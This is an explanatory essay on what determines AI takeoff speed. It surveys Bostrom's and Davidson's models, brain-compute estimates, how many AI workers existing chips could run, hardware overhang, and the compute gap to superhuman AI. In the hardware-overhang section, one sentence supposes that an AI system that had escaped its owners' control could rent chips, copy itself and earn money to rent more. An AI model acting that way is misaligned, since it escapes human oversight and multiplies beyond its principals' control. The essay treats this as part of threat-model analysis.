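# What determines AI takeoff speed: the cost of running, training and improving human-level and superhuman systems

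## What is takeoff speed, and which costs does it depend on?

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) moves from human-level to far superhuman ability. A human-level system here means one that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as a human professional. A superhuman system is much better than the best human experts at nearly all of it. Some forecasters expect the transition to take months, others expect years or decades, and many people doubt that human-level AI will lead to far superhuman AI at all.

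Takeoff speed affects how much power a lead in AI gives a country. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, gives the example of a country six months ahead of its rivals in AI. If AI lets the country make centuries of progress in weapons in those six months, it can probably impose its will on everyone else. If AI only speeds research up a little, the lead is worth about six months of ordinary progress.

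Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed is over how much hardware it takes to run a human-level system and how much more it takes to create a superhuman one. How soon anyone can move from the first to the second depends on how many chips exist and how much more computation better software can get out of them.

### Good's argument and Bostrom's ratio

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen. His premises would hold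 even if every redesign took ten years and gained one per cent, which would be too slow to call an explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later framed the question in terms of returns, meaning how much more ability a system gains by using the ability it has to improve itself.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the rate into a ratio in the book *Superintelligence* (2014):

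rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, effort should rise once AI reaches human level, because success attracts money, and should rise faster after a "crossover", when most of the effort comes from the system itself. Resistance might fall, since a project can buy more hardware or let its system read the whole internet. Bostrom concluded that a takeoff from human-level to superhuman AI would probably be fast (minutes to days) or moderate (months or years), though a slow one (decades or centuries) remained possible.

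The guide's author was unconvinced, mainly about how soon a project would reach crossover, and gave Google as an example. If Google makes web search 10% faster, and its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching the web, the company saves 0.05% of its labour and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is far too weak to matter.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, attacked the other half of the ratio. Write *I* for intelligence, and let the effort be *aI + b*, where *aI* is the system's own contribution and *b* that of outside researchers. If resistance is a constant *k*, then

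d*I*/d*t* = (*aI + b*) / *k*

and intelligence grows exponentially. But resistance may itself rise with intelligence, as it would if a system took the easy improvements first and then had to search longer and longer for the rest. Put *cI + d* in place of *k* and the rate of growth settles, as *I* becomes large, at the constant *a/c*. Growth is then linear and there is no explosion.

If resistance is constant, each doubling of intelligence eventually takes as long as the one before, but if resistance rises in proportion to intelligence, each takes about twice as long as the one before. The doublings keep getting shorter only if resistance falls or effort rises faster than intelligence. Most people now mean this last case when they speak of a fast takeoff. Benthall's algebra does not establish which case is the real one.

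Intelligence has no unit of measurement, a gap that Benthall noted in Bostrom's model. The terms "exponential" and "linear" therefore mean little until someone specifies what they are measuring and on what scale. For example, a quantity that doubles every year on one scale rises by the same amount each year on a logarithmic scale. Later forecasters have mostly measured either the tasks that AI can do or the computation behind it.

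### Where takeoff starts and where it ends

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) defines takeoff speed as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%. The paper weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could make the switch at a profit, and within a year if they gave it priority. Davidson concedes that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. A threshold of 5% might reflect one isolated success such as driverless cars, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

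Other measures of takeoff start roughly where this one ends. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, starts takeoff proper with a "superhuman AI researcher", which makes every human researcher in the field obsolete. It ends takeoff with superintelligence, which is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a plainer test for the starting point, which is whether a company would rather rely on its automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. Such a system need not be human-level in the broad sense, since it might be poor at law or medicine. The group places a "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the leading human experts at virtually everything, between the superhuman AI researcher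 and superintelligence.

Davidson's estimates of takeoff speed vary widely with how it is defined. His best guess is that AI will take three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks in the general economy to 100%. He
 estimates five years for the same transition within hardware and software research, because AI research is probably easier to automate than most work and so reaches 20% earlier. He expects the step from human-level to superhuman AI to take less than a year.

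Cotra finds both "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI) and "superintelligence" too vague to time. Cotra observes that people who forecast AGI soonest tend to mean a weaker form of it, so they predict a longer takeoff afterwards. Cotra instead proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Cotra asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last twenty years, each calendar year would contain once AI had taken over all the intellectual work in these fields. On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology barely changes, and then delivers centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect AI only to raise the pace modestly, or merely to stop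 it from falling.

The labels have changed meaning. Bostrom would class as moderate both Cotra's "slow" takeoff and the months of self-improvement predicted by people who expect a fast one. Hardly anyone now defends a takeoff that lasts minutes, as Bostrom's fast takeoff could.

Cotra's measure also differs from Davidson's in that it tracks AI's effects on the world rather than what AI could do. A capability can exist for years before factories, regulators and customers catch up with it. Davidson considered measuring takeoff by the time economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 30% a year, but set the idea aside because bottlenecks might delay that growth long after the capability had arrived. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, complains that people use "timelines" for different things, including the time until a capability, until a physical effect, and until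 human decisions no longer change the outcome. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that are often made together, though one can accept any of them and reject the next: that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly after it arrives.

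Takeoff speed is also different from the date at which human-level AI arrives. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, forecasts when automated researchers will appear but not how long superintelligence takes after that. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI now expect a very early date and a very slow takeoff. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a debate between two forecasters about an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil gives this about a 20% chance, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives it more than 50%. Their probabilities are about the date of an explosion and don't measure its speed, since one in 2028 might last as long as one in 2040.

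The two quantities may still be correlated, though forecasters disagree about the sign. In Davidson's framework, if AI is easy to develop, it progresses quickly from 20% to 100% of tasks, partly because companies would then be using only a small share of the world's chips for their largest training runs and could rapidly use more. Kokotajlo is less sure that an earlier takeoff would be faster, because if human-level AI comes late, huge stocks of chips will have accumulated, and the first methods to work may be inefficient, with plenty of room for improvement.

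### Training, running and experimenting

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s measures operations per second. AI companies use computing power, or "compute", in three ways. They use training compute to create a model by adjusting its internal numbers over an enormous body of data. They use inference compute to run the finished model, and each additional copy needs more of it. They use experiment compute to test research ideas, usually on small models, before trying them in a large training run. The same chips can often serve all three purposes, but not at the same time.

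According to scaling laws, a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power law in training compute when developers enlarge the model and its training data together. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the error that more compute can remove, so steady improvement requires exponentially growing compute. In its August 2026 forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumed a similar pattern, in which each tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI ability.

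Companies can also get more from the chips they already own. Software progress means better algorithms, data and methods, and its effect is that a given ability takes fewer operations to reach. Davidson's illustration is that one FLOP with the software of 2025 might do the work of ten with the software of 2020. Multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the software gives effective compute. Suppose a company doubles its chips and, over the same period, doubles the efficiency of its software. Its next training run of the same length then has four times the effective compute of the last, exactly as if it had kept the old software and bought four times the chips. For the largest training run Davidson splits the hardware side once more:

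effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. The length of a takeoff then depends on how fast effective training compute grows and on the effective compute gap, which is the factor by which that compute must grow to get from one level of ability to another. If the gap between a human-level and a superhuman system were three orders of magnitude, and effective compute grew by one order of magnitude a year, the step would take three years. It would take less time if AI itself raised the growth rate along the way.

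This improves on a ratio without units, but the unit is less well defined than a physical one such as the kilogram. Saying that new software needs half the compute for the same ability requires a way to measure ability, so effective compute depends on the test one chooses, as the AI Futures Project points out. The group also finds the idea that a single number for training compute determines what a model can do "increasingly fraught". Davidson's framework also assumes that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020. If some ability requires an idea that no amount of compute can replace, the gap cannot be expressed as an amount of compute and the calculation does not apply.

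### From chips to workers to the next system

With these terms in hand the whole mechanism fits into a few lines. Let a company own chips that perform *H* operations a second, and let one copy of its new human-level system need *c* operations a second to work at a human pace. Then

number of AI workers = *H* / *c*

A company with 10²¹ FLOP/s of hardware can run a million AI workers if each needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (round numbers chosen for convenience). The company sets them to AI research, where they improve the software. Better software gives the company more effective compute from the same hardware, which it uses to train the next system. That system is a better researcher and may need less compute to run, and the cycle repeats. If the cycle sustains itself and accelerates while the hardware and human staff stay fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

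The number of AI workers is roughly the available computing power divided by the amount each worker needs to run. People who expect a sudden takeoff and people who expect a gradual one disagree about how large that number will be on the first day of human-level AI. Those who expect a sudden takeoff often point to a hardware overhang, in which chips already installed could run far more copies of a new system than its makers needed to create it. *Superintelligence 6* doubts that much hardware would be idle, because a project would already have used any that was cheap and helpful on the way to human level. The same reasoning applies to having the system read the internet.

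Davidson's estimate that going from human-level to superhuman AI would take less than a year depends almost entirely on the step from workers to software progress. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year in 2023, and human-level AI would multiply the research effort behind it more than tenfold. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) similarly bets that automating AI research will produce so much progress in a single year that AI will at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

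But ideas may get harder to find, which is the same idea as Benthall's rising resistance. Economists describe this with the returns to software research, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. In a simple model with fixed hardware and fully automated research, progress accelerates if *r* is above one and slows if it is below.

Takeoff speed also depends on experiments, which extra workers alone cannot speed up if chips are scarce. A million automated researchers would have to share the same stock of chips for their experiments, and running the researchers themselves would use some of those chips. In the AI Futures Model, faster coding matters less as a project runs short of experiment compute, and the outcome depends increasingly on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. Simulated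 takeoffs from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence therefore range from ones that take a few months to ones that stall until more hardware arrives. Economists measure how far labour can replace chips by the elasticity of substitution, σ, where a value near zero means it can hardly do so at all.

Taste may be hard to automate. A forum post by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, divides it into two skills: judging whether a small result will hold at large scale, which a company can check, and judging whether a measured gain is worth anything in real use, which is much harder to check. If AI acquires the second skill at one-sixth the rate of the first, the post's model predicts top-expert-dominating AI in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if the rates are equal. The slower rate is the post's own assumption, so the twenty-month gap shows how sensitive such forecasts are to that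 rate, but not which date is more credible.

Benthall expected self-improvement to stall at the last step, from software and hardware to a better system. An ideal predictor can improve by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better prior assumptions, or having better data. Its calculations can be at most perfectly accurate, and hardware limits their speed. Its prior assumptions are by definition those it did not learn, so it has no intelligent way to change them, and it must interact with the world to get better data. Benthall is right that these limits exist, but the argument leaves open how far away they are. A system that wastes nine tenths of its operations could still improve tenfold before reaching the limit. The point about data is stronger, because more computation cannot replace observations that nobody has made.

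A better training method also doesn't improve any model until someone uses it in a training run. When the AI Futures Project added this delay to its simulations in August 2026, very fast takeoffs became less likely.

In Cotra's slow view, the cycle still occurs, but software alone does not sustain the acceleration. AI also has to automate the physical work of making more AI, including chip manufacturing. Because factories take longer to build than software takes to write, people would see the physical signs before AI had fully automated science, and the change after that point would take years.

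## How many human-level systems could the available hardware run?

A developer pays to train a model only once, and can then use the same chips to run copies of it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the research funder Open Philanthropy, applied this point to human-level AI in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes. He estimated that whoever creates the first human-level system could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

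The claim rests on one division. Karnofsky assumed that the system would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run:

10³⁰ FLOP / 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

This is enough to run 300 million copies for a year. Both inputs came from Cotra's "biological anchors" report, an earlier forecast that used the human brain as one guide to how much computation AI would need. For the computation needed to run each copy, Karnofsky used a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the full estimate gives about 30 million copies.

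The number of copies a developer can run depends as much on the compute needed for training as on the compute needed to run each copy. The harder a system is to train, the more hardware its developer must have assembled by the end of training, and the more copies that hardware can run. A developer that found a way to train human-level AI with little compute would start with fewer copies on its own chips, though it could rent more chips.

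### The human brain as a guide to running costs

Nobody has built a human-level system, so forecasters can't look up what one costs to run. The brain is the only working example of human-level ability, and Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, tried to estimate how many operations per second would be enough to match it. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and put most weight on a count of the signals that pass between brain cells.

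The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. If each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. A simple model of a signal's effect on the next neuron takes about one floating-point operation (FLOP), and Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

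Karnofsky's training budget of 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough to run about 3 billion copies for a year at the bottom of the range and about 300,000 at the top. If each copy needed 10²¹ FLOP/s, it would be enough for about 30.

A second method takes the computation needed to imitate one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina performs about 10⁹ calculations a second, which implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Scaling up from neural networks that predict how cells in the retina fire gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith treats these higher numbers as weak evidence that the first method's range is too low, but the networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

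The science behind these estimates is unsettled. Neuroscientists can't reliably measure how a neuron processes its inputs while an animal is behaving normally, and one very detailed model of a single neuron could raise the estimate for the whole brain to about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith also uses lower firing rates than many other estimates do, and counts only arithmetic, although computers need memory too.

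A more basic problem for predicting takeoff speed is that Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough *given the right software*, which he noted may be very hard to create. Brains became efficient over hundreds of millions of years of evolution. The first AI system to match people might use a hundred or ten thousand times as much computation as the brain, and nothing in the neuroscience rules this out. The estimate is therefore better evidence about how little computation human-level AI could eventually need than about how much the first such system will need.

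*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, counts about 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. Together they are rated at about 4 × 10²² operations a second, at the low numerical precision that companies often use to run models. That would match about 40 million human brains, assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, and those chips made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

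### Counting tokens

There is another way to do Karnofsky's division, which uses what developers know about language models and leaves out the brain. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let *N* be the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) that it uses for each token, and *D* the number of tokens in its training data. Producing one token takes about 2*N* operations, since each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6*ND*: for each token the model needs 2*N* operations to make a prediction, and about 4*N* more to work out how to adjust its parameters afterwards. So

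tokens the training budget could buy = 6*ND* / 2*N* = 3*D*

The size of the model cancels out. With 15 trillion training tokens, a realistic figure for a large model, the compute budget is enough to generate 45 trillion tokens of output. If an AI worker needs ten tokens a second to keep pace with a person, about three times the speed of ordinary speech, it generates 315 million tokens in a year of nonstop work. The budget is therefore enough to run about 143,000 workers for a year. If every step also takes a hundred times as much hidden reasoning (text the model writes for itself before answering), the number drops to about 1,400.

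These answers are thousands of times smaller than Karnofsky's because he assumes a much larger training run. A model that produces ten tokens a second using 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would have 5 trillion active parameters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the largest known training run in Epoch AI's key figures (Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶), although newer runs may be larger. Karnofsky's model takes the same compute to run, but its training run is about 2,200 times larger than 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, equivalent to training on 33,000 trillion tokens.

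Karnofsky's number therefore applies to a system that is extraordinarily hard to train but costs about as much to run as today's large models. Such a system is possible. For example, human-level skill might require vast amounts of practice on long tasks, which would add to the cost of training without making the model bigger.

But developers who have more compute usually enlarge the model as well as its training data. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule of thumb that a model's running cost grows with the square root of its training compute. If this held up to 10³⁰ FLOP, the running cost and the training data would each rise about 47-fold, and the budget would cover about 6.7 million worker-years. For a training run of that size, this seems a more natural guess than 300 million or 143,000. It still assumes ten tokens a second and no hidden reasoning.

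The calculation also leaves out the compute used for reading. Epoch AI models a typical request from a coding agent, a program that works through a task on its own, as 25,000 tokens read for every 1,000 written. If the model had to process all of them from scratch each time, the number of workers would fall 26-fold. In practice, companies store and reuse much of the earlier computation, so the actual reduction is smaller.

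Takeoff speed depends on how many workers can run at the same time, which depends on the chips that exist. A total in worker-years has to be converted to get that number. If the training run took three months, 143,000 worker-years of computing would be enough to run four times that many workers, or about 570,000, on the same chips for three months.

### What real chips can do

Dividing the chips' rated speed by the operations each worker needs overestimates how many workers the chips can run. Epoch AI examined Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot that has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. At two operations per parameter used, each token takes 64 billion operations. A rack of 72 GB200 chips is rated at 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so at that speed it would produce about 11 million tokens a second. Epoch AI's estimate, which it checked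 against real tests, is 400,000, about 28 times fewer.

Most of the gap comes from the computation needed for reading, because Epoch AI assumed that a system reads eight tokens for each one it writes. Most of the rest comes from relating each token to those before it and from time when chips are idle because data hasn't arrived. To write a token, a chip must fetch from memory both the model's parameters and a stored record of the user's whole session. One fetch of the parameters can serve many users, but each session needs its own record, which grows with the length of the text.

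The same hardware can run far fewer workers on long tasks. Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could write 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 if each request involved reading 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if it involved reading 128,000. If each worker writes ten tokens a second, that is enough for 2 billion workers in the first case and 50 million in the second. If hidden reasoning means each worker needs 100 times as many tokens, these numbers fall to 20 million and 500,000.

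A later estimate covers the chips that manufacturers will build through 2027. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that AI chips depend on, limits how many they can make. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) projects shipments of this memory, calculates how many chips it would allow, and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run at once. For today's most capable models, this gives 33 million to 171 million agents, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Because agents can work nights and weekends, they would supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

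These totals assume that data centres open on schedule and that every chip runs agents. The agents are not human-level systems. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated that OpenAI alone could run tens of millions of digital workers, but only for a narrow set of tasks. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six leading models on real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

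The available hardware could already run tens of millions of today's AI agents, but those agents are not yet as good as human professionals. If a new method made them that good without raising their running cost, companies could put them to work as soon as they installed the new model.

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw arithmetic speed (FLOP/s) grew only 2.6-fold. Capacity grew faster because newer chips also have better memory and communicate better with one another, which agents need and FLOP/s doesn't measure. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that capacity for ordinary text generation grew 3.4-fold a year.

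### Hardware overhang

Karnofsky's argument is the standard case for expecting a hardware overhang when human-level AI arrives. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument with smaller numbers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, which matches the size of the computing clusters that companies expect to have by about 2027. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) points out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, so even a million copies would outnumber them hundreds to one.

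Running only a few human-level systems out of caution would not remove the overhang, because the rest of the world's chips would still be there. Carl Shulman, whom Karnofsky quotes, calls this situation "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Anyone who could rent enough chips, including an AI system that had escaped its owners' control, could start many copies, which could then earn money to rent more chips.

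A developer could also use chips beyond its own. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and much of it is outside the leading AI companies.

The weak point of the argument is that few of these chips are idle. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls it "irregular" to assume that a company would train a digital researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of copies there. Cloud companies use most of the computing power they buy to serve customers. A developer that used its training cluster to run copies would also have to delay training the next model, which the copies are supposed to improve.

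Rising demand makes idle chips even less likely. Epoch AI found that token use was growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the capacity to produce tokens.

The overhang remains even if existing chips are already in use, because installing a different model on a chip is quick compared with building a data centre. If an hour of human-level AI work were worth more than the chip's current work, the chip's owner would have good reason to switch, and customers who already rent chips would switch themselves. Running each copy would then cost what the chip could have earned otherwise.

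A better reason to expect a gradual start is that systems just short of human level will already be running on the same hardware. Suppose 50 million agents that can do all of a professional's work replace 50 million that could do 90% of it. The number of AI workers stays the same, and much of their effect on research and the economy has already happened. The overhang produces a sudden jump only if the last improvement matters a great deal, for example because the weaker agents needed human help too often for anyone to use them at scale.

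### Many copies or fast copies

Amodei expects each of the millions of instances to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at 100 times human speed do as much total work as 100 million at human speed, but the faster copies are much more useful for any job in which each step depends on the one before.

If a problem requires a single chain of reasoning a billion tokens long, one copy would need about 11 months to solve it at 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed that Epoch AI assumed users would accept. At 350 tokens a second, it would need about a month. Running another million copies would not produce the answer sooner unless they could divide up the problem or find a shorter chain of reasoning.

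Hidden reasoning takes time as well as money. A model that writes a hundred hidden tokens for every visible one, at 35 tokens a second, produces a visible token about every three seconds. However many copies were running, each would be far slower than a person who thinks at the ten tokens a second assumed above.

Companies can run more systems at once by running each one more slowly, up to a point. In Epoch AI's model of a GB200 rack, before adjustments for real-world inefficiency, total output rises with the number of users sharing the rack, up to about 870. Beyond that, extra users only slow one another down. With fewer users, each gets answers faster, but the rack produces less in total because it fetches the same parameters for fewer people. For requests that involve reading 25,000 tokens, that limit falls to about 130 users.

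Counting "AI workers" without considering their speed can understate or overstate how much they could accomplish. A few very fast copies might finish in weeks a project that would take a large human laboratory years, while a huge number of slow ones might be delayed by steps that must be done in sequence. Amodei adds that even fast copies may have to wait for the physical world or other software to respond.

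### If the first system costs more than a person

All the large counts depend on copies being cheap to run, and the first human-level system may not be. Developers tend to reach a new level of ability by spending heavily on larger models and on more computation for each problem. Gundlach and colleagues mention that running the model for OpenAI's breakthrough on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, reportedly cost $3,000.

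Current agents may already cost about as much per hour as people do. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the chips served paying customers at current prices, the revenue would be $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Dividing this revenue among a fifth of their estimated number of agents gives $9 to $90 per agent per hour, depending on which ends of the revenue and agent ranges are paired.

Suppose that the first human-level system costs $5,000 an hour to run, a hundred times as much as a professional paid $50 an hour. One copy running nonstop would cost about $44 million a year. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. That entire budget would pay for about 900 copies, which would work as many hours as 3,800 full-time staff. They would add usefully to the thousands of people who do frontier research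 today, but they would be far fewer than hundreds of millions. Anthropic would also have no chips left for its customers or its experiments.

How long such a system stays too expensive depends on how fast its running cost falls. If it costs *k* times too much, and the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year, then

years until it is competitive = log *k* / log *g*

Roodman and Bye (2026), in Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a system that is a hundred times too expensive would become competitive in about 1.8 years.

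Gundlach and colleagues give a slower rate. They calculated the cost of running three tests from model prices between April 2024 and late 2025 and the number of tokens each model used. Among models that offered the best score for their price, they estimate that the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on a set of hard science questions and 12-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was also about 5-fold, but it was based on so little data that the cost may not have fallen at all.

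Some of this fall comes from competition and cheaper chips. To limit the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, since companies selling access to the same model can't charge much more than it costs them. They then removed the effect of falling hardware prices. The remaining fall, about 3.2-fold a year, is their estimate of software progress. At this rate the hundredfold excess disappears in about 4 years, or about 3 if chips also keep getting cheaper at the rate they assumed.

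The 3.2 estimate for the science questions has a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8, which would make the delay anything from about 2.4 to 11 years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

The cost of the *best* system may fall more slowly than these rates suggest, because they all measure the cost of matching what AI can already do. Once one model has reached a score, other developers know it is possible and can train smaller models on its answers. When the first system reaches human level, developers will not yet have trained smaller models to imitate it. A small model may also match a large one on a particular test but not at a whole job, in which case the fall in price overstates how much cheaper the ability has become.

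Developers have also tended to put their cost savings into better models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the tests on new models stayed flat or rose over the period, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Epoch AI expects the price of access to the largest models to rise if demand keeps growing faster than the supply of chips.

Some evidence points in the other direction. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their scores on the science questions, the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Abilities that AI has only recently acquired may have the most inefficiency left to remove. If the price of running the first human-level system also fell 31-fold a year, a system that began a hundred times too expensive would become competitive in about 16 months.

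If the first human-level systems needed a lot of computation to run, that would probably delay the enormous populations of AI workers by one to four years and make the start of takeoff more gradual. The numbers would still grow quickly. If the capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year and software progress cut the computation per copy 3.2-fold a year, a company with a constant share of the world's chips could run about 15 times as many copies each year as the year before. The 900 copies in the example would become about 13,000 after one year and 200,000 after two, even if they did nothing to reduce the computation they need.

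## How much more does a superhuman system cost to train, and how soon could that be paid for?

A million copies of a human-level system are still human-level workers, so a company that wants a superhuman system has to train one. The cost depends on the effective compute gap between the human-level and superhuman systems. Nobody has trained either, so people estimate the gap from older AI models, game-playing programs and animal brains.

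### Davidson's guess of 10,000

The most detailed estimate covers an earlier step, from AI that can do only 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can readily do all of them. Davidson's best guess is that training the second system would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. His full *Takeoff speeds report* measures effective compute as the number of operations each system's training would have needed with 2020 algorithms, so that software progress doesn't distort the comparison.

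The largest training run of 2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. His median guess was that human-level AI would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He also judged that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 300 times the largest 2022 run, would still not produce AI able to do 20% of tasks. On these estimates, training human-level AI would take at most a billion times as much compute as training AI able to do 20% of tasks.

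Davidson got a smaller estimate from language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took roughly 300 times the effective compute of GPT-2 (2019). He roughly guessed that two more jumps of that size would take AI from doing a fifth of language tasks to doing all of them, a gap of about 100,000 times in effective compute. He cut this to 10,000 because newer ways of training gain more from each increase in compute.

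Some skills also take far more compute to teach than others. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, has about as many parameters as GPT-1, but its training took about 20,000 times the compute. Part of the reason is probably that feedback comes slowly in a long match. Developers can judge a model's answer to a question within seconds, but they may have to wait a month to judge how well it managed a month-long project. A month contains about 260,000 ten-second periods. If the easiest fifth of tasks can be taught with feedback after ten seconds and the hardest tasks require feedback after a month, the hardest could take over 100,000 times as much compute to teach. Davidson gave this argument little weight, because it isn't clear that the wait for feedback matters so much.

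Evidence from brain size suggests a much smaller gap. From studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson estimated that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. Twenty-four such increases would make a brain about ten times as large and add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. A model ten times as large also needs about ten times as much training data, so training it takes about 100 times the compute. The gap would shrink to about threefold if the IQ range were narrower and the larger model could learn from the same amount of data.

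But AI's abilities are more uneven than a low IQ implies. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which nobody with an IQ of 45 can do in their head. AI may become able to do 20% of tasks by relying on its strongest subjects, long before it is any good at its weakest, and this widens the gap.

Practical difficulties might narrow it again. Davidson imagines 100 small tasks, with each job made up of 90 of them, and supposes that AI is too awkward to use in a job until it can do 80 of the 90. If AI masters the tasks one at a time in random order, it will be useful in almost no jobs until it has mastered most of them, and will then become useful in nearly all jobs at about the same time.

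Davidson gave each of these considerations a weight from 1 to 5, then settled on a gap of 10,000 using judgement rather than a formula. His estimate is higher if human-level AI is harder to build. He puts the gap at 100 to 1,000 if 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough with 2020 algorithms, and at 100,000 to a million if it would take 10³⁸ or more. These estimates imply a gap well below 10,000 if human-level AI arrives within a few years.

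### The step above human level

Davidson did not estimate the gap between human-level and superhuman AI in the same way, and there is no reason to expect it to match the gap he did estimate. Much of his gap comes from AI being better at some tasks than others. By the time AI does its worst tasks as well as a professional, it will be far better than any professional at its best ones. To become superhuman at nearly everything, it then only has to improve at the tasks where it lags. The size of the gap to superhuman AI therefore depends on how much compute it takes to go from a professional's skill at those tasks to well beyond anyone's.

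The usual argument for a small gap compares humans with chimpanzees. Human brains have around four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013 that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. Davidson used the comparison to estimate training compute. If a human brain performs three times as many operations a second as a chimpanzee's, and better "software" adds another factor of three, then the human brain is like a model about ten times as large, which would take 10 to 100 times the compute to train.

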